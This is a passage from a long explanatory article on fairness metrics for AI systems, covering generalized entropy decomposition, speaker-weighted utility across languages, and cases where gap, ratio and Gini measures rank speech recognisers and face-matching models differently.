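between-group part = Σ (n_g/n) × [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1] ÷ (α(α − 1))

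Here n_g is the size of group g, μ_g is its mean benefit, and E_g is the index computed on its members alone. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their group's mean benefit. At α = 2, the split is the ordinary rule that total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means, with each term divided by 2μ².

In the example, the variances inside the three groups are 0, 0.6875 and 0.1875. Weighted by group size, they average 0.4 × 0.6875 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.35, and the within-group part is half of that, 0.175. The group means differ from the overall mean by 0, 0.25 and −0.25. Their weighted variance is 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05, and the between-group part is half of that, 0.025. The two parts add up to 0.2.

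Classifier 2 gives the same ten people benefits of (0, 2) in Group 1, (2, 0, 1, 1) in Group 2 and (0, 2, 1, 1) in Group 3. Its index is higher, at 0.3, but every group's mean is exactly 1, so its between-group part is zero. An auditor who looked only at that part would prefer Classifier 2, even though it makes six mistakes to Classifier 1's four. It also gets both members of Group 1 wrong. One received an undeserved loan and the other was wrongly refused one, so the errors cancel in the group's average.

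A between-group part of zero is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds, and it differs from equalized odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates). Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that equalized odds makes the between-group part zero when the same share of each group deserves a "yes", but it may not when the shares differ. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 20% of deserving applicants and wrongly approves 10% of the others in each of two groups. The mean benefit is 0.95 in the first group if half its applicants are deserving, and 1.07 in the second if a tenth are.

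### When the benefit is simply right or wrong

The simplest benefit function, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, has an awkward consequence. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of the squared benefits equals the mean benefit m, so

E(2) = (m ÷ m² − 1) ÷ 2 = (1/m − 1) ÷ 2

The whole index depends only on average accuracy. A system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.125, no matter whom it gets wrong. This dependence on accuracy alone holds for any positive α, because 1 and 0 don't change when raised to a positive power.

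If each of the 1,000 users of the voice assistant from the first section makes one request, and it understands 939 of them, its index is 0.032. The index would still be 0.032 if the 61 failures included all 20 speakers of the minority language. Reporting this number as a measure of unfairness is therefore just reporting the pooled average in another form. Only the split into between-group and within-group parts contains information about groups.

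### Why the between-group part is usually tiny

Suppose two groups of equal size have mean benefits of m + d/2 and m − d/2, so that the gap between them is d. Each mean lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance of the group means is d²/4. Dividing by 2m² gives

between-group part = d² ÷ 8m²

If a system is right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, the accuracy gap d is 0.2 and the average accuracy m is 0.8. The between-group part is then 0.04 ÷ 5.12 = 0.0078. The whole index is 0.125, so the 20-point gap accounts for only 6% of it.

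With right-or-wrong benefits and two equal groups, the between-group share of the index is d² ÷ [4m(1 − m)], where d is the difference between the groups' average benefits and m is the overall average. If a system is right 100% of the time for one group and 90% for the other, the share is 0.01 ÷ 0.19, or 5.3%. All of the system's failures fall on one group, yet about 95% of the index is "within-group" unfairness. Nine in ten members of the worse-served group still get a correct answer, and the difference between them and the tenth who don't counts as inequality within the group.

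Economists faced the same problem with incomes. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, report that differences between racial groups accounted for 8% of income inequality in the United States, 16% in Brazil and 38% in South Africa. They point out that the usual calculation divides between-group inequality by total inequality, which is what between-group inequality would be if every household were its own group. No realistic division into a handful of groups could come close to that total.

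They propose instead dividing between-group inequality by the largest value it could take with the same incomes and the same number and sizes of groups. On this scale, South Africa's share rises from 38% to over 50%. Brazil and Panama both have a share of about 16% on the usual scale, but Panama's rises to well over a third while Brazil's barely changes. For the system with accuracies of 100% and 90%, the share is 100%, because no other way of distributing the same failures between two equal groups would produce a larger gap.

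Small between-group shares have influenced policy advice. In a 1983 study cited by Elbers and colleagues, the economist Sudhir Anand found that differences between ethnic groups accounted for 15% of income inequality in Malaysia, and recommended that the government concentrate on inequality within ethnic groups. The economist Ravi Kanbur has objected to this kind of inference. His *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions* (2003) examines what normative significance such splits have. Elbers and colleagues report his earlier argument that a small between-group share doesn't make the difference in averages unimportant, because social stability can break down once that difference passes some threshold.

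### Fairer between groups, less fair overall

Speicher and colleagues tested the split on two datasets. Adult contains census records of 44,434 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of 5,786 criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend within two years, with "won't reoffend" as the desirable answer. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on each dataset and varied how many people the classifier approved.

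For logistic regression on COMPAS, the total index peaked at about 0.6, while the between-group part, for groups defined by race and gender, never exceeded 0.01. The peak is not very informative because it comes from the strictest setting, where the classifier predicts that everyone will reoffend. About 55% of defendants did not reoffend, and they get a benefit of 0 while the rest get 1, so the formula for right-or-wrong benefits gives (1/0.45 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.61. At their normal settings, the classifiers had total indices between 0.134 and 0.151 and accuracies between 65% and 67%. The between-group share was noticeably smaller for the random forest than for the other two classifiers under some groupings, such as gender alone. It also grew as Speicher and colleagues combined gender, race and age into more and smaller groups. They prove that splitting groups further can never reduce the between-group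 part, which equals the whole index when each person is a separate group.

To see what happens when a developer tries to make the groups equal, they trained logistic regression classifiers on COMPAS using a method from Zafar and colleagues that pushes the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants together. They tightened this constraint in steps from 1 (no constraint) to 0 (the tightest). As the between-group part fell, unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously. Between 0.8 and 0.6 the total index also rose, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint.

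They also prove a general result about classifiers that reach a given accuracy. If the one with the lowest total index doesn't also have the lowest between-group part, the one that does must have a higher total and a higher within-group part. Its total must be higher because otherwise it would itself have had the lowest total, and its within-group part must then be higher because its between-group part is lower. The theorem compares two ideal classifiers, so it doesn't show that equalising groups makes things worse than in the system a developer started with. The COMPAS experiment shows this only for some settings of one method on one dataset.

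In later experiments, Jin and colleagues limited the total index during training and measured the between-group part. As they relaxed the limit, the between-group part fell on Adult and rose on COMPAS, so controlling total unfairness did not reliably control unfairness between groups. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses the split at α = 2 to check the training method CNACR, which had narrowed the differences between groups' true positive rates on Adult and on a US dataset about public health coverage. Over 100 runs, this improvement did not come with more unequal treatment inside groups.

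Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, questions whether the two conflict in principle. In one example, an employer adjusts a hiring model that favours men, and a man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews and he did not. Binns argues that people who disagree about this case usually disagree about unstated assumptions, such as what the selection is for and what caused the original imbalance, and that group and individual measures can express the same moral concerns. If past discrimination affected the labels, the "deserved" outcomes used in the index are wrong for some people, so part of a rise in the total index may reflect a correction rather than greater unfairness to individuals.

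### The axioms

Speicher and colleagues justify the index by listing properties that a measure of inequality should have:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who receives which benefit.
- *Population invariance*: copying the whole population any number of times changes nothing.
- *The transfer principle*: moving some benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person lowers the index, provided the two don't swap places.
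- *Zero-normalisation*: the index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes nothing.
- *Subgroup decomposability*: the index splits into a within-group and a between-group part for any partition.

Many indices, including the Gini coefficient, have the first five properties, but few have the last, decomposability. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) restates a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks: any scale-independent measure that is decomposable belongs to the generalized entropy family. Speicher and colleagues omit decomposability when they cite the theorem, although it is the property that excludes the Gini coefficient.

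Decomposability is also the most disputable of the six. It implies that, if group averages and sizes stay the same, a change in inequality inside one group affects the total in the same way however far away the other groups are. According to Elbers and colleagues, Kanbur thinks this conflicts with evidence that people pay special attention to how their own racial, ethnic or regional group is doing.

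The weights in the within-group part cause another difficulty. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) notes that only the mean log deviation (α = 0) weights each group's internal inequality by its share of the population, and only the Theil index (α = 1) weights it by its share of total income. At α = 2, the weights in the ten-person example are 0.2, 0.625 and 0.225. Groups 2 and 3 both have four members, but Group 2's index counts nearly three times as much because its members have a higher average benefit. An auditor who wants equal-sized groups to count equally would need α = 0, but that index takes the logarithm of μ/b, which is infinite for anyone with a benefit of 0, including every wrongly refused applicant.

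### Who chooses the benefits and alpha

The axioms don't determine the benefit function, and the choice can decide which system is fairer. These are the results for the two classifiers from the ten-person example at α = 2, under three of the benefit functions that Speicher and colleagues describe:

| Benefit | Total, Classifier 1 | Total, Classifier 2 | Between groups, Classifier 1 | Between groups, Classifier 2 |
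|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision − deserved + 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 1 if correct | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 if approved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Classifier 2 is fairer between groups in the top row, the two classifiers tie in the middle row, and Classifier 1 is fairer in the bottom row. Speicher and colleagues say that the choice of benefit values should depend on the context and may be difficult. They also point out an odd result of their own default values. Suppose 10% of applicants deserve a loan and the algorithm cannot tell which ones. Refusing everyone is right 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056, while approving everyone is right 10% of the time but counts as much fairer, with an index of 0.012.

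The constant added to the benefit can change which algorithm counts as fairer. Jin and colleagues generalise the benefit to a × (decision − deserved) + c, and in a worked example they use benefits of 2, 3 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. If one algorithm wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, another wrongly approves 15%, and neither makes any other errors, their indices with benefits of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.056 and 0.048, so the second algorithm is fairer by this index. With 2, 3 and 4, they are 0.0054 and 0.0064, so the first is fairer. Jin and colleagues recommend a large c relative to a because the index then varies less from sample to sample, but they warn that if c is too large, the index becomes too small to reveal unfairness.

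In speech and language work, the benefit is usually a quality score. *SD-QA* (Faisal, Keshava et al., 2021) applied the index to 24 language varieties with F1 or 1 − WER as the benefit, although 1 − WER is negative when the error rate exceeds 100%.

The choice of α can also reverse a ranking. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, applied the index to recommender systems, with the average exposure of each supplier's items as the benefit. On a dataset of beer reviews, where the suppliers are breweries, they compared several methods for spreading exposure more evenly. Two of them gave these results with the same underlying recommender (lower is fairer):

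| α | FairRec | ElasticRank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.56 |

FairRec does better when the index is most sensitive to breweries that get very little exposure, and ElasticRank does better when it is most sensitive to those that get a lot. On some datasets, though, one method came first at all four values of α. Li and colleagues recommend reporting several values of α. At α = 0 they had to add a trillionth of the mean to every supplier's exposure, because some suppliers had none. Each supplier with no exposure then adds about 27.6 to the sum before averaging. If they had used a millionth of the mean, each would add about 13.8.

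Two of Speicher's co-authors soon proposed a different kind of measure. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, argue that inequality indices mislead when systems differ in their average benefit. In their example, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Any inequality index gives the equal model the better score, although four of the five people do better under the other and the fifth loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues suggest raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and averaging the results. Any gain then raises the score, but gains for people who have little raise it more. With a power of 0.5, the equal model scores 0.894 and the unequal one 0.996. If benefits are only 1 or 0, however, this measure also reduces to average accuracy.

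## Should every group count equally, or every person?

Any average over groups depends on how much weight each group gets. The macro average weights all groups equally, while the pooled average weights each group by its share of the test data, which may reflect only what was easy to collect. A population-weighted average weights each group by its actual population. The choice matters most for languages, which range from a handful of speakers to hundreds of millions.

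### One exponent for the weights

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that covers both kinds of weighting. For each language l they calculate a *utility* u_l, which is the technology's performance in that language divided by the best possible performance. If nobody knows the best possible performance, they divide by the best score that any language has reached. They also give each language a weight, which they call *demand*. If n_l is the number of speakers,

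d_l = n_l^τ ÷ Σ n^τ

and the overall score is

M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l

M_τ runs from 0, when the technology helps nobody, to 1, when it works perfectly in every language. At τ (tau) = 1, a language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers, so M is the population-weighted average. Blasi and colleagues call this the demographic view. At τ = 0, every n^τ equals 1, so all languages have the same weight and M is the macro average, which is the linguistic view. Values of τ between 0 and 1 are compromises between the two views.

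If a language with n speakers has a weight proportional to n^τ, the weight per speaker is proportional to n^(τ − 1). *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 691.6 million speakers of Hindi and 1.6 million of Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. At τ = 1 a Bodo speaker counts as much as a Hindi speaker, at τ = 0.5 about 21 times as much, and at τ = 0 about 432 times as much.

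Suppose a developer must choose between two systems for speakers of Hindi, Nepali (3.4 million), Dogri (2.8 million), Manipuri (2.2 million) and Bodo. System A has a utility of 0.90 in Hindi and 0.50 in each of the other four languages. System B has a utility of 0.80 in Hindi and 0.70 in each of the others.

| τ | Hindi's share of the weight | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.580 | 0.720 | B |
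| 0.25 | 51% | 0.703 | 0.751 | B |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.782 | 0.771 | A |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.823 | 0.781 | A |
| 1 | 99% | 0.894 | 0.799 | A |

A is 10 points better in Hindi and 20 points worse in the other languages, so A has the higher weighted average whenever Hindi has more than two thirds of the weight. Hindi's weight reaches two thirds at about τ = 0.37.

The exponent also determines which languages a funder would work on first. Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much improving each would raise M. When the exponent emphasised speakers, the top priorities were populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already serves fairly well. A balance between speakers and languages favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and an emphasis on languages favoured those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

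### Adding a Gini coefficient

Khanuja and colleagues used M with τ = 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers. Because that version shows little about differences between languages, they also reported a Gini coefficient across languages. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) extended this pairing to 6,671 languages. It collects datasets and system results for many language tasks and reports utility at τ = 1, utility at τ = 0 and the Gini coefficient for each task.

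The Gini coefficient in both papers counts each language once, so it can give a different ranking from speaker-weighted utility. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.110 for A and 0.022 for B, which favours B. If each language counted in proportion to its speakers, A's coefficient would be 0.006, because almost everyone speaks Hindi and gets the same service.

In the Indian study, Khanuja and colleagues found that training the base version of the language model MuRIL on Hindi examples instead of English ones raised average speaker-weighted utility from 55.9 to 61.0 out of 100, while the Gini coefficient stayed at 0.76. Weighting by speakers also changed which model looked better on question answering. MuRIL had a higher unweighted average over the tested languages than another model, XLM-R (76.1 against 75.7), but XLM-R had the higher speaker-weighted utility (56.6 against 53.8).

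These are some of the *GlobalBench* results:

| Task | Utility, τ = 1 | Utility, τ = 0 | Gini | Share of world population covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.4489 | 0.0067 | 0.9920 | 59.34% |
| Finding answers in a text | 0.3460 | 0.0020 | 0.9975 | 44.46% |
| Classifying pairs of sentences | 0.3465 | 0.0019 | 0.9976 | 39.02% |
| Machine translation | 0.0485 | 0.0002 | 0.9987 | 10.58% |

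Classifying pairs of sentences has a higher speaker-weighted utility than finding answers in a text, but a worse Gini coefficient. The differences are in the fourth decimal place, so this reversal means little. The paper's conclusion describes finding names as the least equitable task, but it has the lowest Gini coefficient in the table, which makes it the most equitable.

For finding names, utility is 0.4489 when speakers count equally and 0.0067 when languages do. Most of this gap comes from coverage, not from systems working better in large languages. The results span 60 languages, so even perfect scores in all of them would give a utility of only 60 ÷ 6,671 = 0.009 at τ = 0, where languages count equally. Dividing each utility by its maximum for the covered languages gives about 0.76 when speakers count equally and 0.74 when languages do, so systems did only slightly better in the large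 covered languages than in the small ones.

### Languages without test data

*GlobalBench* gives a score of zero to any language without a dataset, and Khanuja and colleagues do the same in their main results. They studied 23 languages (India's 22 officially scheduled languages and English) and found a mean Gini coefficient of about 0.77 for the best models. For comparison, they cite estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

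The effect of the zeros is easy to calculate. If m of K languages have scores and the rest count as zero, the Gini coefficient is

G = 1 − (m ÷ K) × (1 − G_m)

where G_m is the coefficient among the m tested languages. These are the results for the MuRIL base model trained on English examples:

| Task | Languages tested, of 23 | Gini, tested languages | Gini, all 23 | Gini, all 23, if the tested languages were equal |
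|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 10 | 0.047 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6 | 0.086 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 0.048 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Question answering | 4 | 0.030 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Without new test sets, no improvement to a model could have brought the mean below 0.75. Among the tested languages, the mean ranged from 0.035 to 0.101 across the models, so the 0.77 mostly reflects missing test sets. The comparison with incomes is misleading because it treats an untested language like a household with no income, when a model may work tolerably well in that language.

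There are still reasons to score languages without test data as zero. Developers can't show that a model works in a language without a test, and these languages often have little training data too. If evaluators leave them out, a benchmark of three well-served languages looks almost perfectly equal. Song and colleagues also want to reward people who build datasets, and under their rule a new dataset raises the score immediately.

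However, the score can rise even when no user gets better service. The rule also produces odd results about who needs help. In *GlobalBench*, Portuguese ranks as the most under-served language for finding answers in a text, because the datasets collected so far overlooked it.

*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) instead used Google Translate to create missing tests for the 100 most widely spoken languages. Languages without a test then get a measured score instead of a zero, but the translated test may contain errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how such errors and other evaluation details skew multilingual results. On one test that models nearly solve in English, GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French, which has plenty of training data, and the other models also did relatively badly in French.

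Another option is to average whatever results are available. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models on 14 language games in 30 languages, but Chinese had results for only 13 of the games. Chinese came second overall, behind English, and its average was two to six points higher because of the missing game.

### The case for each weighting

The argument for counting speakers is that a person doesn't matter less because many others speak the same language. Choosing system B over A in the example would give 691.6 million people worse service so that 10 million could have better service. Across thousands of languages, τ = 0 would give a language with a few thousand speakers the same weight as Mandarin, which has hundreds of millions.

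However, speaker weights can leave small languages with almost no effect on the score, just as small groups barely affect a pooled average. If system A failed completely in all four smaller languages, its score at τ = 1 would fall only from 0.894 to 0.887, so a developer optimising this score would have almost no reason to support those languages. Equal weights prevent this, and they also suit people who think a language has value beyond its usefulness to its current speakers.

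Speaker numbers are a rough guide to who needs a technology. Song and colleagues count only first-language speakers and acknowledge that this ignores everyone who uses a second language. Khanuja and colleagues add first, second and third-language speakers, which gives a total of 1,566 million for India, where the 2011 census counted about 1.2 billion people. Neither method distinguishes Bodo speakers who would be content to use a system in Hindi from those who can't.

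Utility is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Blasi and colleagues warn that a score may not be linearly related to real usefulness. If a system with a utility of 0.50 is too unreliable to use and one with 0.70 isn't, speakers of the four smaller languages lose much more under system A than the 20-point difference suggests.

In one experiment, the two goals conflicted less than the example implies. Khanuja and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of labelled examples for finding names in text. With 5,000 examples, splitting them equally among seven languages gave the large version of MuRIL a speaker-weighted utility of 78.2, compared with 74.8 when all the examples were in Hindi. XLM-R also did better with the equal split, by one point. With only 1,000 examples, the equal split was better for MuRIL and slightly worse for XLM-R. Extra examples help most in languages a model has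 seen little of, so a developer who cares only about the number of people served may still do best by dividing the examples among languages.

Existing research follows neither principle very closely. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate GDP of a language's users was a better predictor of how many papers are published on it than the number of users.

### Is a language the right unit?

Weighting every language equally requires someone to decide what counts as one language. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* merges 30 separately coded varieties into Arabic and 19 into Chinese. *GlobalBench* keeps Mandarin and Wu Chinese apart and lists both among the three most under-served languages for finding names in text.

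Suppose an evaluator splits a language with n speakers into k varieties of equal size. Before rescaling, their combined weight is k × (n/k)^τ, or k^(1 − τ) times the original. Splitting Arabic into 30 equal parts would multiply its weight by 30 at τ = 0 and by 7.7 at τ = 0.4, the value that Song and colleagues use to rank under-served languages. At τ = 1 the weight would stay the same, which is a strong practical argument for counting speakers, since the line between a language and a dialect is often political.

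Even when languages are weighted by their number of speakers, a language's score may not apply to all of them. Blasi and colleagues assume that every language has a standard version that all its speakers understand and accept, which they call an oversimplification. In their finer data on Swahili question answering, utility was about 10% lower for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. Khanuja and colleagues note that Hindi alone comprises 58 dialects, so the quality of service may vary considerably among the 691.6 million speakers covered by its single score.

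### Weighting in 2025 and 2026

Recent multilingual evaluations usually give each language equal weight or report a separate score for each language, which avoids the question. Pomerenke and colleagues cover up to 200 languages, and their headline score for a model is its average across all the languages. They use speaker numbers to choose and sort languages and to sample translation partners, but not to weight the average.

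Some evaluators sort languages into tiers by the amount of data available. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) does this with seven languages and recommends reporting results for every language because averages can hide weak ones. Its low-resource tier contains Arabic, Russian and Hindi, so a weak result there affects hundreds of millions of people. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports each model's score in each language. Across models, the scores range from 58.8 to 73.3 for Quechua and from 82.7 to 97.4 for Russian.

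AI companies tend to publish a table of scores by language without choosing how to weight the languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each language's score as a percentage of the English score. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, OpenAI had professional translators translate a knowledge test for GPT-5 and published results for each language. Readers can find the lowest score among the languages the company chose to test, but every other language has a weight of zero.

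Several independent evaluations report the lowest-scoring language. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested TypeSafe AI's model on reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. The median accuracy was 91.1%, but ten varieties scored below 70%, and the lowest, Nigerian Fulfulde, scored 37.4%. The median would be the same if all ten had scored zero. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, reports strong overall results but gaps of up to 68% between languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) lists the ten lowest-scoring languages for each model, but only within a sample of 100, because some of the others had too little data for a fair comparison.

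The lowest-scoring language isn't always a small one. *Language Equality has a Price* found that, among the 24 official languages of the European Union, GPT-5.4 scored lowest in Romanian, at 74.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lowest in Spanish, at 70.0.

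## Do the metrics disagree about real systems?

Fairness metrics often disagree about real systems. In several recent tests of speech and face systems, the system with the best average differs from the one that looks fairest by the max-min ratio or the Gini coefficient, and the "fairest" one is sometimes close to useless. Few of these studies were designed to compare summary metrics, but most publish a score for every group, so anyone can calculate the missing metrics.

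### Nine speech recognisers

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings to find out whether recognisers that contain a large language model treat some speakers worse than older designs do. They measured fairness by the max-min ratio of word error rates, which they prefer to the gap because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rates.

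More than half the recordings come from Fair-Speech, a dataset from Meta in which people in the United States read the same set of prompts. These are the results for four of the nine systems across seven ethnic groups. The gaps and Gini coefficients were calculated from the published rates.

| System | Overall WER | Worst group's WER | Gap | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | 32.2 | 41.6 | 15.3 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
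| Granite-8B | 8.0 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 2.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 3.03 | 0.21 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 3.13 | 0.21 |

Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest WER of all nine systems for each of the seven groups, so it also has the best average and the best worst-group score. It has the smallest gap too, but it ranks only fourth by the ratio. The system that ranks first by the ratio is wav2vec2, an older system without a language model that gets about a third of the words wrong.

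Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec2's result "low-accuracy parity" and name Granite-8B as the fairest of the competitive models. That judgement is sensible, but it rests on the average, not the ratio. Even Granite-8B makes about 40% more errors than Qwen3-1.7B on Black speakers' recordings. Unlike the other figures, the ratio shows that Qwen3-1.7B still makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio.

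On accents, one group causes most of the trouble. For this test they used Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and compared six accents of English. Three sizes of Whisper came out like this:

| Metric | Small | Medium | Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall WER | 16.6 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| Macro average over accents | 12.8 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Worst accent's WER | 20.3 | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| Gap | 14.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
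| Ratio | 3.23 | 3.15 | 5.34 |

Large v3 has the lowest overall WER and does best on four of the six accents, but Medium is better by every other metric in the table. The main reason is Indian English, on which Large v3 sometimes invents text or repeats a phrase over and over. Across 511 recordings, it added 495 words that nobody said. Because a few recordings can produce so many errors, the 95% confidence interval for its WER on Indian English runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. Another sample of recordings could have given Large v3 the better macro average.

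Ginjala and colleagues also blanked out 30% of the audio in Fair-Speech. The ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine systems, which on its own would suggest that they had become fairer, even though Whisper Small's WER rose from 11.5% to 57.8%.

The largest ratio on undamaged audio was 15.05, for Whisper Small across 21 first languages. That figure may be unreliable. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that most differences between first languages in Fair-Speech are not statistically significant, because each language has too few speakers.

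### Removing layers from one recogniser

The metrics can also disagree about successive versions of one system. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built a recogniser from Whisper Large v2 and a language model. They then made it cheaper to run by removing layers from the Whisper part, two at a time, and retraining the component that connects the two parts. They fixed their three fairness metrics (worst group, gap and ratio) before the analysis. On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest WER at every stage, and Kolluri and colleagues compare them with Asian speakers:

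| Layers removed | Overall WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 1.92 |

A developer would remove two layers to get the best average, none to get the best worst-group score or gap, and eight to get the best ratio. Removing eight leaves a system that makes 51 errors for every 100 words Black speakers say.

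The first step is the most worrying in practice, because the overall figure improves by half a point while Black speakers' WER rises by 0.9 points. Both changes are statistically significant, but Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the change could come from randomness in training.

Kolluri and colleagues describe similar results differently depending on the metric. On Fair-Speech, they use the gap and conclude that removing layers widens the disparity. On Common Voice, they use the ratio and conclude that accent gaps "do not clearly widen", though they acknowledge that the gap in points grew on both datasets. The WER on Common Voice rose from 15.8 to 24.8 for Indian and South Asian accents and from 11.1 to 17.8 for US accents, so the gap grew from 4.7 points to 7.0 while the ratio fell from 1.42 to 1.39. The pattern on Fair-Speech was the same but stronger.

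### Choosing a reference group

In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) compared bias measures on five Dutch speech recognisers. Three were versions of a model they trained from scratch, and two were Whisper Small before and after fine-tuning on Dutch speech. The five speaker groups were native children, native teenagers, native speakers over 65, non-native teenagers and non-native adults, with 45 to 71 speakers in each.

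Their overall bias measure averages the differences between each group's WER and that of a reference group, which can be either the best-served of the five groups or standard speakers (native adults). On recordings of people talking to a machine, untuned Whisper is the most biased of the five systems when the reference is the best-served group, at 18.85 points. When the reference is native adults, it is by far the least biased, at 1.58 points, while the others score between 21 and 26.

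Untuned Whisper looks good in the second comparison because it did very badly on native adults. Its WER on their telephone conversations was 54.1%, only slightly better than the other groups' average of about 56%. It also had the worst average of the five systems.

Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure with the best-served group as the reference. On the same recordings, the version of their own model trained with the most varied audio has the worst score on that measure, 0.71, although it had the lowest WER of the five systems for every group.

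### Four metrics for matching faces

In Öztürk and colleagues' test of multimodal models, FaceLLM-8B did best on the gap and Qwen2-VL-2B did best on the Gini coefficient. The test also included the max-min ratio and the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean. Eight models gave usable results. On 10,000 comparisons from the face dataset IJB-C, including 670 between African faces and 5,000 between Caucasian faces, three different models came first, depending on the metric. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

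| Model | Equal error rate | Gap | Ratio | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.059 |

Qwen2-VL-2B ranks first on the ratio and the Gini coefficient, while Idefics3-8B ranks first on the comparison with the geometric mean. When Öztürk and colleagues compared women with men, rather than comparing ethnic groups, FaceLLM-8B came first on all four metrics.

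All four metrics use only false matches, so they don't reflect how often a model recognises two images of the same person. When each model's threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts 10% of pairs of different people, Idefics3-8B comes first on every metric except the Gini coefficient, where Qwen2-VL-2B is narrowly ahead. But at that setting FaceLLM-8B recognises 98.0% of pairs of the same person, while Idefics3-8B recognises 84.4% and Qwen2-VL-2B only 40.3%.

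On a second dataset, RFW, which has 6,000 pairs in each of four ethnic groups, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest equal error rate for every group but the worst score on all four fairness metrics. Ovis1.5 had the best ratio (1.10) and Gini coefficient (0.020), but it was wrong about half the time.

A real system using FaceLLM-8B with a single threshold would treat groups very differently, so the model's poor fairness score is not just an artifact of its accuracy. The equal error rates use a separate threshold for each group, while the fairness metrics use one threshold for everybody. FaceLLM-8B's gap of 47.8 points and ratio of 4.76 imply that its false match rates at the shared threshold ranged from about 13% to 61%. Ovis1.5 was still worse for every group, wrongly accepting roughly three quarters of the pairs in each.

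The RFW comparison also tests models at different levels of strictness, which weakens it. Some models give so few distinct similarity scores that no threshold makes their false match and false non-match rates equal. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, has an equal error rate of 34%, but its false match rates in the fairness test work out at about 8% to 25%.

### Content moderation in eleven languages

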